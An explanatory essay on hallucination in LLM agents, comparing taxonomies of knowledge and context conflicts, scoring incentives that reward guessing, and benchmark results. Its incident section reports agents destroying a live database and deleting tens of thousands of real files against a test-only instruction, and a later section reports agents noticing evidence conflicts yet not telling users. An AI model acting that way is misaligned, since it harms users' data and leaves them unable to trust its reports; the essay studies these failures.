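# Hallucination in LLM agents: knowledge conflicts and context conflicts

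## What hallucination means for an agent, and the two kinds

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, where it plans a step, calls a tool such as a search engine or a command line, reads the result, and plans again until the task is finished. Hallucination means output that is false or that the material given to the model does not support. A person who reads a chatbot's hallucination can decide whether to act on it, but an agent's hallucination can be a command that a computer carries out.

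At each step of the loop, the model uses two sources of information. The context is everything the model can read at that moment: the user's request, documents, tool results and its own earlier output. Parametric knowledge is what the model can recall from training.

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the old backups on a server, which holds an older backup that works and a newer one that failed halfway through. The agent needs to know how the delete command behaves, which it recalls from training, and which backups are sound, which it can learn only from the listing on the screen. If it wrongly recalls that the command prompts for confirmation, it might run the command on the whole folder, expecting to answer "no" for the backup worth keeping. The command then deletes both backups without prompting. Alternatively, the agent might recall the command correctly but overlook the word "failed"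 beside the newer backup, so it keeps that one and deletes the only good copy.

### The survey's definitions

*Advances and Challenges in Foundation Agents* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) names each of these failures. This book-length survey divides the threats to an agent into extrinsic ones, which come from its interactions with memory stores, other agents and the environment, and intrinsic ones, which come from its own parts: the "brain" (the LLM itself), perception and action. The first version, from March 2025, covers hallucination in section 18.1.3, as one of the safety threats to the brain. The same group includes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in the model's input), misalignment and poisoning. Most of these involve an attacker, but hallucination can occur without one, as in the backup case, where both the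 user and the task are honest. The abstract of the August 2025 revision keeps the split between intrinsic and extrinsic threats, but section numbers can differ between editions, as they do in RealKM's serialisation of the book, *Advances & challenges in foundation agents* (2025).

Liu and colleagues define a knowledge-conflict hallucination as output that contradicts established facts or the agent's "own internal knowledge base", regardless of the context it has for the task. They compare this to a closed-book setting, in which the model has only its training to rely on. The false memory of a confirmation prompt is an example. A context-conflict hallucination is output that contradicts the context or is not supported by it. This is the open-book setting, in which the model has a document, image or set of instructions to consult but departs from it. The overlooked "failed" is an example of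 this second kind.

The survey illustrates the two kinds with a figure. In one example, a user asks who won the 2020 United States presidential election, and the model answers Donald Trump in one reply and Joe Biden in another. In the other, a user asks for a description of a picture of a person strolling on a beach, and the model adds a surfboard that isn't there.

### A metric that does not measure falsehood

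Liu and colleagues also give a formula for a "hallucination metric", H. It works on the attention mechanism, the part of an LLM that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) take in information from the others.

Each token starts as a vector, its embedding. For token *i* the model compares a "query" computed from that token with a "key" computed from every token *j*, and turns the comparisons into weights A*ij* that are positive and sum to one. The new representation of token *i* is then a weighted average,

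o*i* = Σ*j* A*ij* v*j*,

where v*j* is a "value" vector computed from token *j*. Now nudge each embedding by a small vector whose length is at most ε, recompute the weights, and call the resulting representation õ*i*. (In the survey's equations only the query changes. The keys and values stay where they were.) The metric adds up the squared changes over all tokens:

H = Σ*i* ‖õ*i* − o*i*‖².

The survey's reasoning is that a high H means the nudge has seriously altered the representations, and altered representations make wrong tokens more likely.

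A small example shows the problem with this. If a token attends to two others, whose values are 1 and 0, with weights (0.5, 0.5), its representation is 0.5. If the nudge moves the weights to (0.6, 0.4), the representation becomes 0.6 and the token adds 0.1² = 0.01 to H, whether the final answer is true or false. Moving the weights to (0.4, 0.6) also adds 0.01, so H doesn't measure whether the nudge pushed the model towards the right answer or away from it. With no nudge, H is zero for every answer, including a confident false one.

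That last point matters most for the backup case, where the agent's input was unperturbed but its memory was wrong. H would be zero even though the folder was emptied. The formula has no term for the facts or the listing, so it also cannot distinguish a knowledge-conflict hallucination from a context-conflict one. It measures how easily the model's internal representations shift. That could well be a risk factor for some errors, but the survey reports no measurement of H on any model that would show this.

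### Where the definitions blur

The verbal definitions are more useful than the formula, but they are loose. "Knowledge conflict" covers falsehood, contradiction of what the model itself has stored, and (going by the election figure) disagreement between two answers to one question. These don't always occur together. A model that learned a wrong date in training will repeat it every time, so its answers are false but agree with each other and with everything it has stored. In the election example, one of the two conflicting answers is correct. Asking the model the same question several times and looking for disagreement will therefore catch some falsehoods but miss the ones it repeats every time, which could include an error about the delete command.

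The closed-book idea also fits agents badly, because an agent always has some context. When an agent assumes there is a confirmation prompt that nothing on the screen mentions, the assumption is both false and unsupported by the context, so on a literal reading both definitions apply. It is better to distinguish the two kinds by where the answer should have come from.

The term "context conflict" has a different problem. Liu and colleagues include cases in which untruthful material in the context misleads the model, such as when it goes along with a user's mistaken statement. In those cases the model agrees with its context, so the two are not in conflict. In the backup case, a faulty monitoring program might have written "ok" beside the broken backup. The agent would then read the listing correctly, believe it, and delete the good copy. That agent trusts the context too much, while the agent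 that overlooked "failed" paid too little attention to it, so the two errors need opposite corrections. Training an agent to stick more closely to what it reads should help with the overlooked word, and would help with the false memory too if the command's manual were on the screen. It does not prevent the error caused by the faulty listing, and may make that error more likely.

An older division handles this better. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier surveys of language models separated factuality hallucinations, which contradict verifiable facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's input. If "input" includes the whole context, any output can be checked separately for each kind, and it may have one without the other.

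| What the agent does | True? | Faithful to the context? | Liu and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a confirmation prompt that nothing on screen mentions | No | The context is silent | Knowledge conflict |
| Overlooks "failed" and treats the newer backup as good | No | No | Context conflict |
| Believes a listing that wrongly shows "ok" | No | Yes | Context conflict, by their discussion |
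| Rejects a manual that wrongly promises a confirmation prompt | Yes | No | Context conflict, by their definition |

The last row is an awkward case for the definition. The agent correctly remembers how the command works, ignores the mistaken manual, and saves the backups. Its output still counts as a hallucination under a strict reading because it contradicts the context.

### Rival taxonomies, and another sense of "knowledge conflict"

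*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations differently. It defines a set F(*q*) of acceptable responses to a query *q* and counts any response outside that set as a hallucination. It then divides hallucinations into factual errors, faithfulness errors (the output ignores the user's instructions) and logical inconsistencies. A response also counts as a hallucination if every statement in it is true but nothing in the training data supports it, because the model was merely lucky. This is a reasonable concern for agents, since a model that guesses correctly about a delete command may do harm the next time it guesses. The drawback is that "hallucination" then covers some true statements.

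Li and colleagues also report a distinction by Ji and colleagues between the two cases covered by "contradicts or is unsupported by." An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a summary changes a date in a document. An extrinsic hallucination adds something nobody can verify against the source, such as a plausible detail the document never mentions. That detail might still be correct. These terms are unrelated to the intrinsic and extrinsic threats of Liu and colleagues.

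Surveys use these labels differently. *Large Model Based Agents* (2024), a survey of networks of agents, uses "context-conflicting hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with what the agent produced earlier in a conversation, and "knowledge-conflicting hallucination" for output that contradicts a plug-in knowledge base, an external store the agent consults. Liu and colleagues would classify contradicting a document just fetched from such a store as a context conflict, so two surveys published within about half a year of each other give the same error opposite names. *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to agents, uses a single definition that covers divergence from the user's input, from earlier output and from world knowledge, without naming them separately.

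More confusingly, one line of research uses "knowledge conflict" to mean a disagreement between sources of information, most often between the context and the model's parametric knowledge, rather than an error. This line includes Rongwu Xu and colleagues' 2024 survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* and *Task Matters* (2025), which uses the clearer phrase "context-memory conflict". *KC-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle such conflicts, argues that the problem is broader in agents, because an agent has to reason over many sources that may contradict one another and change as it works.

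Suppose that, according to the manual in the context, the delete command deletes without asking, but according to the model's memory, it asks first. This is a context-memory conflict, and either source could be correct. The agent hallucinates only if it resolves the conflict wrongly and produces something false or unsupported.

### Why acting raises the stakes

Lin and colleagues describe the agent's loop as a decision problem. The world has a true state, s*t*, which the agent never sees directly. The agent relies on a belief state, b*t*, which is its picture of the world at step *t*. It forms a plan from the belief state and the goal, then chooses an action based on the belief state and the plan. After the action changes the world, the agent forms an observation of the new state, writes to its memory, and updates the belief state to b*t+1*.

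In their equations, the belief b*t* is an input to all of the agent's own operations except writing memory. This includes perception, where the observation depends on the new state of the world, the action taken and the prior belief. An agent that already believes the newer backup is good may interpret the next listing based on that belief. Since b*t+1* depends on b*t*, an error can also carry over from one step to the next.

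The paper's example is a smart-home command to turn off the lights, which works 90 percent of the time and fails the other 10 percent because of network delays or system errors, leaving the lights on. An agent that issues the command and assumes success holds a false belief one time in ten. That assumption doesn't look reckless at any single step, but over ten such commands, if the failures are independent and the agent checks none of them, the chance that all its beliefs about the lights are correct is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

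Errors can enter at five stages in this scheme, and the backup case can go wrong at every one:

- Reasoning: the agent takes "old" to mean everything except the latest file, whatever its condition.
- Execution: it turns a sound plan into the wrong command.
- Perception: it misreads the listing.
- Memorization: it writes "newer backup verified" into its notes when it has verified nothing.
- Communication: it passes that note to a second agent, which has no reason to doubt it.

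This scheme classifies errors by where in the loop they arose, while Liu and colleagues classify them by what the output conflicts with, so the two can be used together. The misread listing is both a perception error and a context conflict. Lin and colleagues stretch the word "hallucination". They define agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations", and their reasoning category includes sub-tasks done in the wrong order, such as deleting before checking, which many people would call bad planning. But they are plainly right about the consequences. A chatbot's error usually stays in one reply, whereas an agent's error can pass through many steps before anybody looks and end in a change to real files, devices or accounts.

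In July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test database and destroyed it, according to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("'The database is destroyed. I am to blame': how an AI reported its mistake") (Antipov, 2026). Backups restored only part of the data. The kind of hallucination depends on what the agent could read. It contradicted its context if its settings showed that it was connected to the live system, but filled a gap with a guess if nothing showed this.

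A case from September 2026 shows the false belief more clearly. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to change only a test copy of a project, but the agent deleted roughly 48,000 of the real project's files in 103 seconds. At about 466 files a second, the deletion was too fast for anyone watching to step in. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* qualifies the story with "allegedly". Cross attributes the deletion to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. The agent misread where the test copy ended, so the explicit instruction made no difference because the agent was wrong about which files it covered.

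Not every destructive mistake by an agent is evidence of hallucination. On November 4, 2026, Claude deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber some pages. Cross reports that Baude recovered the files from earlier versions kept by Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes the agent attributing the deletion to its "own carelessness", which doesn't identify a false belief about the files or the command. The explanation can also be unfounded, because the same model generated it after the event.

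## Knowledge conflicts: how an agent comes to act on false recalled facts

### Gaps, contradictions and stale facts in the training text

The agent that emptied the backup folder falsely recalled that the delete command asks for confirmation. An error like this can begin in the model's training text, which covers facts very unevenly. Einstein's birthday appears many times, while most people's birthdays appear once or never. Similarly, thousands of pages show how to delete a file, but perhaps only one manual page explains what an unusual option does.

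Training text also contains contradictions, sometimes legitimately. Some Linux systems set up the standard delete command to ask an administrator for confirmation before removing each file, and others don't, so two accurate tutorials can contradict each other. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) uses the term "intra-memory conflict" for the uncertainty and instability that contradictory training data can cause in a model. Augenstein's research group built a question set, DynamicQA, that separates facts that never change from those that change over time and those that depend on one's viewpoint. The group detected conflicts by measuring semantic entropy, which is high when a model's possible answers to a question differ in meaning rather than only in wording. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman,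 2025) also traces factual contradictions to conflicting training data, as well as to confusion between similar entities, as when a model names Dammam instead of Riyadh as the capital of Saudi Arabia.

Text that was correct when somebody wrote it may be wrong by the time the model recalls it. Suppose a software company renames a function a month after training ends. The training data contains only the old name, in thousands of working programs, so the model gives that name every time. Its answers would have low semantic entropy even though they are wrong.

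### Why training for likely text produces falsehoods

Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model would tend to produce errors even if every training document were true. They developed the argument further in a Nature article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. It links the task of writing a valid statement to the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

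Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The source of the training data produces only valid texts. The model gives each text *x* a probability p̂(*x*), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. Now use the same model as a judge. Half the time, show it a text from the source of the training data, and half the time an error picked at random. Count its verdict as "valid" if p̂(*x*) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err*IIV* (for "is it valid?") is the share of wrong verdicts, then

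err ≥ 2 × err*IIV* − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For the set of all texts whose probability is above 1/|E|, δ is the gap between the set's total probability under the model and its total probability under the source of the training data.

Suppose the question is one person's birthday, which the model never saw, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. It classifies every false date correctly but misclassifies the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so err*IIV* is 1/2. No date clears the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also about 99.7 percent.

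A model can avoid the bound by always answering "I don't know", which counts as valid. But if only a tenth of the source's answers to this question are "I don't know", the model gives that answer 90 percentage points too often, so δ is 0.9 and the bound falls just below zero. Pretraining discourages this, because a model with a large δ can lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities until δ reaches zero. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after later training.

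For facts with no pattern behind them, the Nature article ties the error rate to something countable. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With at least 99 percent probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E*c*| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E*c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays). The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 birds a watcher records are each the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20 percent. The facts seen once are therefore not the ones the model must get wrong, since it could memorise those. They indicate how many facts it never saw.

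Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. This holds only roughly, and only when the number of training examples is very large, because the lower bound subtracts a term that shrinks as that number grows. The term is about 0.12 with a million examples, which removes more than half of the 20 percent, and about 0.005 with a billion.

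The general bound holds for any model, provided the training source contains no errors. The singleton bound also requires that each question have one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, with one way to write it, and that users ask questions in the same proportions as the training data. Birthdays come close to meeting these conditions, but software names follow conventions, so a model can often guess them. Kalai and colleagues discuss invented references as an exception. Models have been notorious for producing them, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in many places and so should have a low singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Popular software packages may well resemble references more than birthdays.

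### Scoring that rewards a guess

When developers train a model further after pretraining, they could teach it to withhold doubtful answers, but the usual tests give them little reason to. Suppose a model is 30 percent sure of an answer. If a right answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, guessing averages 0.3 points and abstaining scores 0, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should abstain.

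If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly pairs the 75 percent threshold with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) With no penalty the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score.

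Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong answer scores no worse than admitting uncertainty. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software. A coding agent that stops because it cannot tell which function to call gets the same zero as one that submits a broken repair.

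In the Nature article, Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring method affects whether a simple safeguard appears to help. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 short factual questions, first directly and then with a consistency check. In the check, the model answered twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced right ones. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49 to 36 percent, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. When the same responses were scored with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the check raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.21.

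Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, as some school exams do. When they tried this, the models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher.

This is good evidence that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look like a drop in performance. It doesn't show how much of models' current guessing comes from developers pursuing such scores. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

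### Error rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests models on hard factual questions that they must answer from memory. At the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68 percent of all questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In the table, the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

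| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | about 22% | about 5% |
| "Hallucination rate" | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score (a wrong answer costs 1) | 46 | 54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gives between four and five times as many wrong answers. Carbon leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with about a tenth for Fable. Fable is the better choice for a trivia game, but Carbon looks much safer for an agent about to run an irreversible command from memory.

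Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Fable's rate is 69 percent, but about a quarter of the answers it gives are wrong. A model that refuses every question would get a perfect score, so the rate is of little use without the accuracy figure. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 percent, which means it answered at most 4 percent of all the questions wrongly.

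A gain in accuracy can hide a rise in hallucination. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 versus 65.4 percent) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6 versus 63.6 percent), and the net score did not change. Anthropic reports the same pattern for a sister model, Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers.

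The improvement over a longer period is large. When the test launched in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Carbon scored 54 on a harder version, from which Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that models had largely mastered. The questions are difficult by design, so none of these figures estimates how often a model errs in ordinary use.

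### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no amount of training could bring the error rate to zero. They represent the world as a computable function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one input wrong.

Their proof is a diagonal argument. We list every model at every stage of its training as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and every possible input as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. We then choose f so that f(s₀) differs from h₀'s answer to s₀, f(s₁) differs from h₁'s answer to s₁, and so on. Every model is then wrong at least once. To make every model wrong infinitely often, we choose f(sᵢ) to differ from the answers of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ. For example, h₅ is then wrong on s₅ and every later input.

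This shows that no training procedure can produce a model that is right in every possible world of this kind, but not that a model must err in the actual world, because the proof picks f specifically to contradict the models. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) nevertheless concludes from this proof that developers should stop aiming to eliminate hallucination and concentrate on detection, containment and human checks. That may be good advice, but the proof alone doesn't justify it.

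Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models with no further training. Their counterexample is a system with a database of answers and a calculator, which answers a fixed set of questions and well-formed sums and otherwise says "I don't know". Xu and colleagues had anticipated something like this, and accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates (although under their formal definition "I don't know" is itself an error whenever f gives some other output). But they argue that as soon as a model answers a question outside its training data, the answer is wrong in some possible world, which for the calculator would be one where 3 + 8 is not 11.

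The counterexample shows that a system can avoid false answers altogether by answering very little. It leaves open whether a broadly useful model could recognise every gap in its own knowledge.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection, that a model can fail on infinitely many inputs and still almost never fail. If the number *n* comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, for instance, a model that fails on every number above 20 fails about once in a million draws. The paper proves that, with a suitable algorithm, enough good training data and prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of language or facts, so "enough" could mean an impractical amount of data.

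The impossibility result applies only partly to agents. Xu and colleagues note that their theorem for individual models doesn't apply when a model can draw on outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database, because the model then learns about f from a source other than training examples.

### How a false memory becomes an action

An agent doesn't always consult such sources before it acts. It may try to install a package (a bundle of code from a public registry) that has a plausible name but doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails, the error message enters the context, and the agent tries something else. The same happens if the agent calls a tool that its harness, the software that runs its loop, doesn't provide.

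Invented parameters can be more dangerous, because some programs ignore options they don't recognise. An agent might ask a backup service to delete a folder and include a "preview only" setting that it remembers from a different service. If the backup service ignores the setting, it deletes the folder and reports success. Outdated memories can cause the same problem. If a newer version of the service keeps a command but changes its default behaviour, the old call still runs and the agent gets no error message.

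An attacker can also register the invented package name and fill the package with malicious code, so that an install command that would have failed harmlessly installs that code instead. Spracklen and colleagues' 2025 study *We Have a Package for You!* measured how often models invent package names, using 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code written by 16 models. On average, at least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 percent for openly available models. The models invented 205,474 different names in total. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43 percent of cases, the name came back in all ten runs.

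Those models date from 2024 or earlier and wrote code without installing anything, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would install a package it had invented. The repetition is more worrying, because an attacker can ask a model a common programming question, note the package name it invents, and register that name. An agent that checks whether the package exists before installing it will then find the attacker's package.

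## Context conflicts: how an agent departs from the evidence in front of it

An agent with the backup listing in its context can still go wrong in three ways. It can misread the listing by overlooking the word "failed". It can read the word correctly, take twenty other steps, and then act as though the newer backup were good. Or it can notice that the listing disagrees with something it remembers, and trust the wrong one.

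### Misreading and losing track

To tell these failures apart, an experimenter has to know both what is true and what the model could see. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) uses test environments in which a program tracks the true state, controls what the model sees, and marks its answers to "probe" questions. The gridworlds are simple game boards on which objects drift down rivers and rooms flood or catch fire. The chess environment starts from real positions and adds 14 random legal moves, so that the model can't rely on memorised games. The terminal environment uses records of an agent working on 110 software tasks at a Linux command line. The tested model reads a record, typically 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, and answers questions about it.

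The table gives the share of wrong answers from GPT-5.5, which had the lowest overall error rate in all three environments.

| What the probe tests | Gridworld | Chess | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: reading what is visible now | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Memory: tracking what earlier observations showed | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Causation: working out effects and their causes | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
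| Uncertainty: recognising that the evidence gives no answer | 0.1% | not tested | 23.1% |
| Compound: combining several pieces of evidence | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

In the gridworlds, GPT-5.5 almost never misread what was in front of it, but it got a quarter of the causal questions wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was similar, with error rates of 1.7 percent on perception questions and 25.2 percent on causal ones. Many of the causal questions require the model to simulate the future, such as working out which squares will still be passable once the water has risen. The memory questions can require a similar calculation. In one level, a notice board lists where objects were before the river moved them, and models tended to repeat the notice instead of working out how far the objects had drifted.

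More reasoning didn't reliably help. Opus 4.6 made fewer causal errors (20.1 percent) with extended reasoning off. Liu, Gangal and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate states. But in the terminal environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved steadily as it reasoned for longer.

The weakness in simulation is also less general than the gridworld figures suggest. GPT-5.5 answered nearly all the chess questions correctly, and the terminal's causal questions mostly concern the causes of events already in the record. Its main problem in the terminal was answering when the record didn't contain the answer, as one would expect of a model trained under scoring that rewards guesses. The terminal questions were also filtered for difficulty, so the 23 percent error rate doesn't represent everyday use.

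Older agents sometimes failed even to read the screen. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collects situations in which agents tend to hallucinate, freezes each one just before the critical decision, and asks models for the next action. In one situation, an office agent has to message several people about their passwords. It finishes with Mike Chen and tries to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but its click command is malformed and the screen stays on Mike's chat. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

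In these frozen situations, where the screen doesn't change as the agent expects, GPT-4o took a hallucinated action 38.5 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20.5 percent. These rates are approximate, because the model that judged the actions agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time. Newer models have long since replaced both agents.

### When memory and context disagree

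Even an agent that reads its context correctly may have to choose between that context and what it remembers. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 open models that, for example, the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them what Poland's capital is. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often. 17 of the 31 models also gave it more often for countries that people write about a lot. Every model was more likely to accept the false claim when a fluent passage supported it than when a single sentence did. Post-training had no consistent effect. It made Qwen3 models rely on memory less and Ministral-3 Instruct models rely on it more.

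The wording of the prompt could outweigh all of this. Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt had a question-and-answer layout, but did so 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". These were bare text completions of at most ten tokens, so the percentages won't apply to agents, but they make it hard to say that a model simply "trusts" its context or its memory.

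Differences in the evidence may also explain why earlier studies seemed to get conflicting results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two of them. In a 2021 study that swapped one name for another in a passage, models kept the remembered answer 47 percent of the time. In a 2024 study that used fluent counter-evidence, models followed the context 96 percent of the time.

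Conflicts between memory and tools are common, at least in weaker models. Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked models the same questions twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. GPT-4o's two answers disagreed on 14 percent of questions, and a small Llama model's answers disagreed on 83 percent. Mathematics and science produced the most disagreements.

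### Noticing a conflict without telling the user

Instead of picking a side at once, an agent can look for more evidence or escalate, which means telling the user that a doubt remains. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do either. It covered five configurations, each pairing a model with a harness: Nemotron-Orchestrator-8B in ToolOrchestra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in OpenHands, and two sizes of Qwen3.5 (9 and 27 billion parameters) in Qwen-Agent.

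For the controlled conflicts, each model answered a factual question in two formats, and the question was kept only if both answers matched, a sign of a stable belief. The agent then received the question with two contradictory passages. The matched control used the same question with two passages that agreed with each other and with the truth. Claude Code has no result here because Sonnet 4.6 showed no stable beliefs on these questions. The other four configurations all lost more than 30 points of accuracy when the passages conflicted, including OpenHands with GPT-5, which fell from 58.4 to 3.2 percent.

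These scores are oddly low, because choosing between the two passages at random would score about 50 percent if one of them held the expected answer. Either something drew the agents towards the wrong passage or the marking was unusually strict, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret.

The other conflicts arose naturally during long research tasks from three benchmarks, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. Sun and colleagues chose questions that the model had answered wrongly from memory, and kept only those where it stood by its answer when asked to check. The controls were different questions, which may have been easier or harder than these. On GAIA, Claude Code did better with conflicts (82 percent) than without (56 percent), but its conflict group had only 11 questions.

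Three measures describe how an agent handled a conflict:

- **Identify** is a score for whether the agent, before its final message, named a specific disagreement or missing fact. It penalises both missed conflicts and needless flags.
- **Solve** covers the tasks in which the agent noticed a gap. It is the share in which the agent then made another tool call, never repeated an identical call, and finished within the step limit. It counts the attempt, whether or not the answer was right.
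- **Escalate** covers the conflict tasks that the agent got wrong. It is the share in which the final message told the user about a specific disagreement or alternative answer. A vague "I'm not certain" doesn't count.

Claude Code had the highest Identify score, 90 percent on BrowseComp, but its Escalate rate there was zero. It got roughly 50 questions wrong and didn't mention the conflict in any of those final answers. Across all combinations of agent and benchmark, the fitted Escalate rate fell from about 38 percent where accuracy was lowest to under 10 percent where it was highest. Users may therefore get the fewest warnings from the agents they have most reason to trust. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, mentions of the right answer clustered in the first tenth of the run, so some agents had come across it early and moved on.

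Sun and colleagues then added a short paragraph, which they call a clause, to each agent's instructions. The agent had to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, identify what conflicted with what, and still give a final answer that stated any remaining doubt.

| Benchmark and agent | Escalate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MoNaCo, OpenHands (GPT-5) | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1 → 23.2 |
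| MoNaCo, Claude Code | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3 → 3.7 |
| MoNaCo, Qwen-Agent (9B) | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9 → 25.9 |
| BrowseComp, Claude Code | 0.0% → 3.9% | 55.2 → 56.0 |

GPT-5 could evidently report doubts when asked. Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much harm an unflagged error does. If we treat its MoNaCo accuracy as the share of right answers (the benchmark also gives partial credit for close numbers), then out of 100 questions GPT-5 gave about 69 wrong answers without a warning originally and about 30 with the added paragraph. A user who checks every flagged answer might well accept seven fewer right answers in return.

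But Escalate ignores right answers, so it doesn't show how many warnings were false alarms. An agent that attached a named alternative to every answer would score 100 percent. GPT-5's accuracy on the MoNaCo controls also fell, from 50.2 to 37.3, so the drop wasn't limited to questions on which it held a false belief. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the changes between the default and prompted runs were statistically significant.

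The study also can't show whether a low Escalate rate comes from the model or the harness, because GPT-5 ran only in OpenHands and Sonnet 4.6 only in Claude Code. The measures are somewhat noisy, since the GPT-5 judge that assigned the labels matched the majority of three human annotators on 70 percent of a sample for Identify and 72 percent for Escalate.

### How a false note outlives the evidence

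Agents on long tasks keep notes because the whole trajectory may not fit in the context. If an agent writes "newer backup verified" without checking, it can later rely on that note and delete the older backup. The deletion is consistent with the agent's context, because the false note is now part of it. Lin and colleagues describe agents as implicitly assuming that stored memory is accurate.

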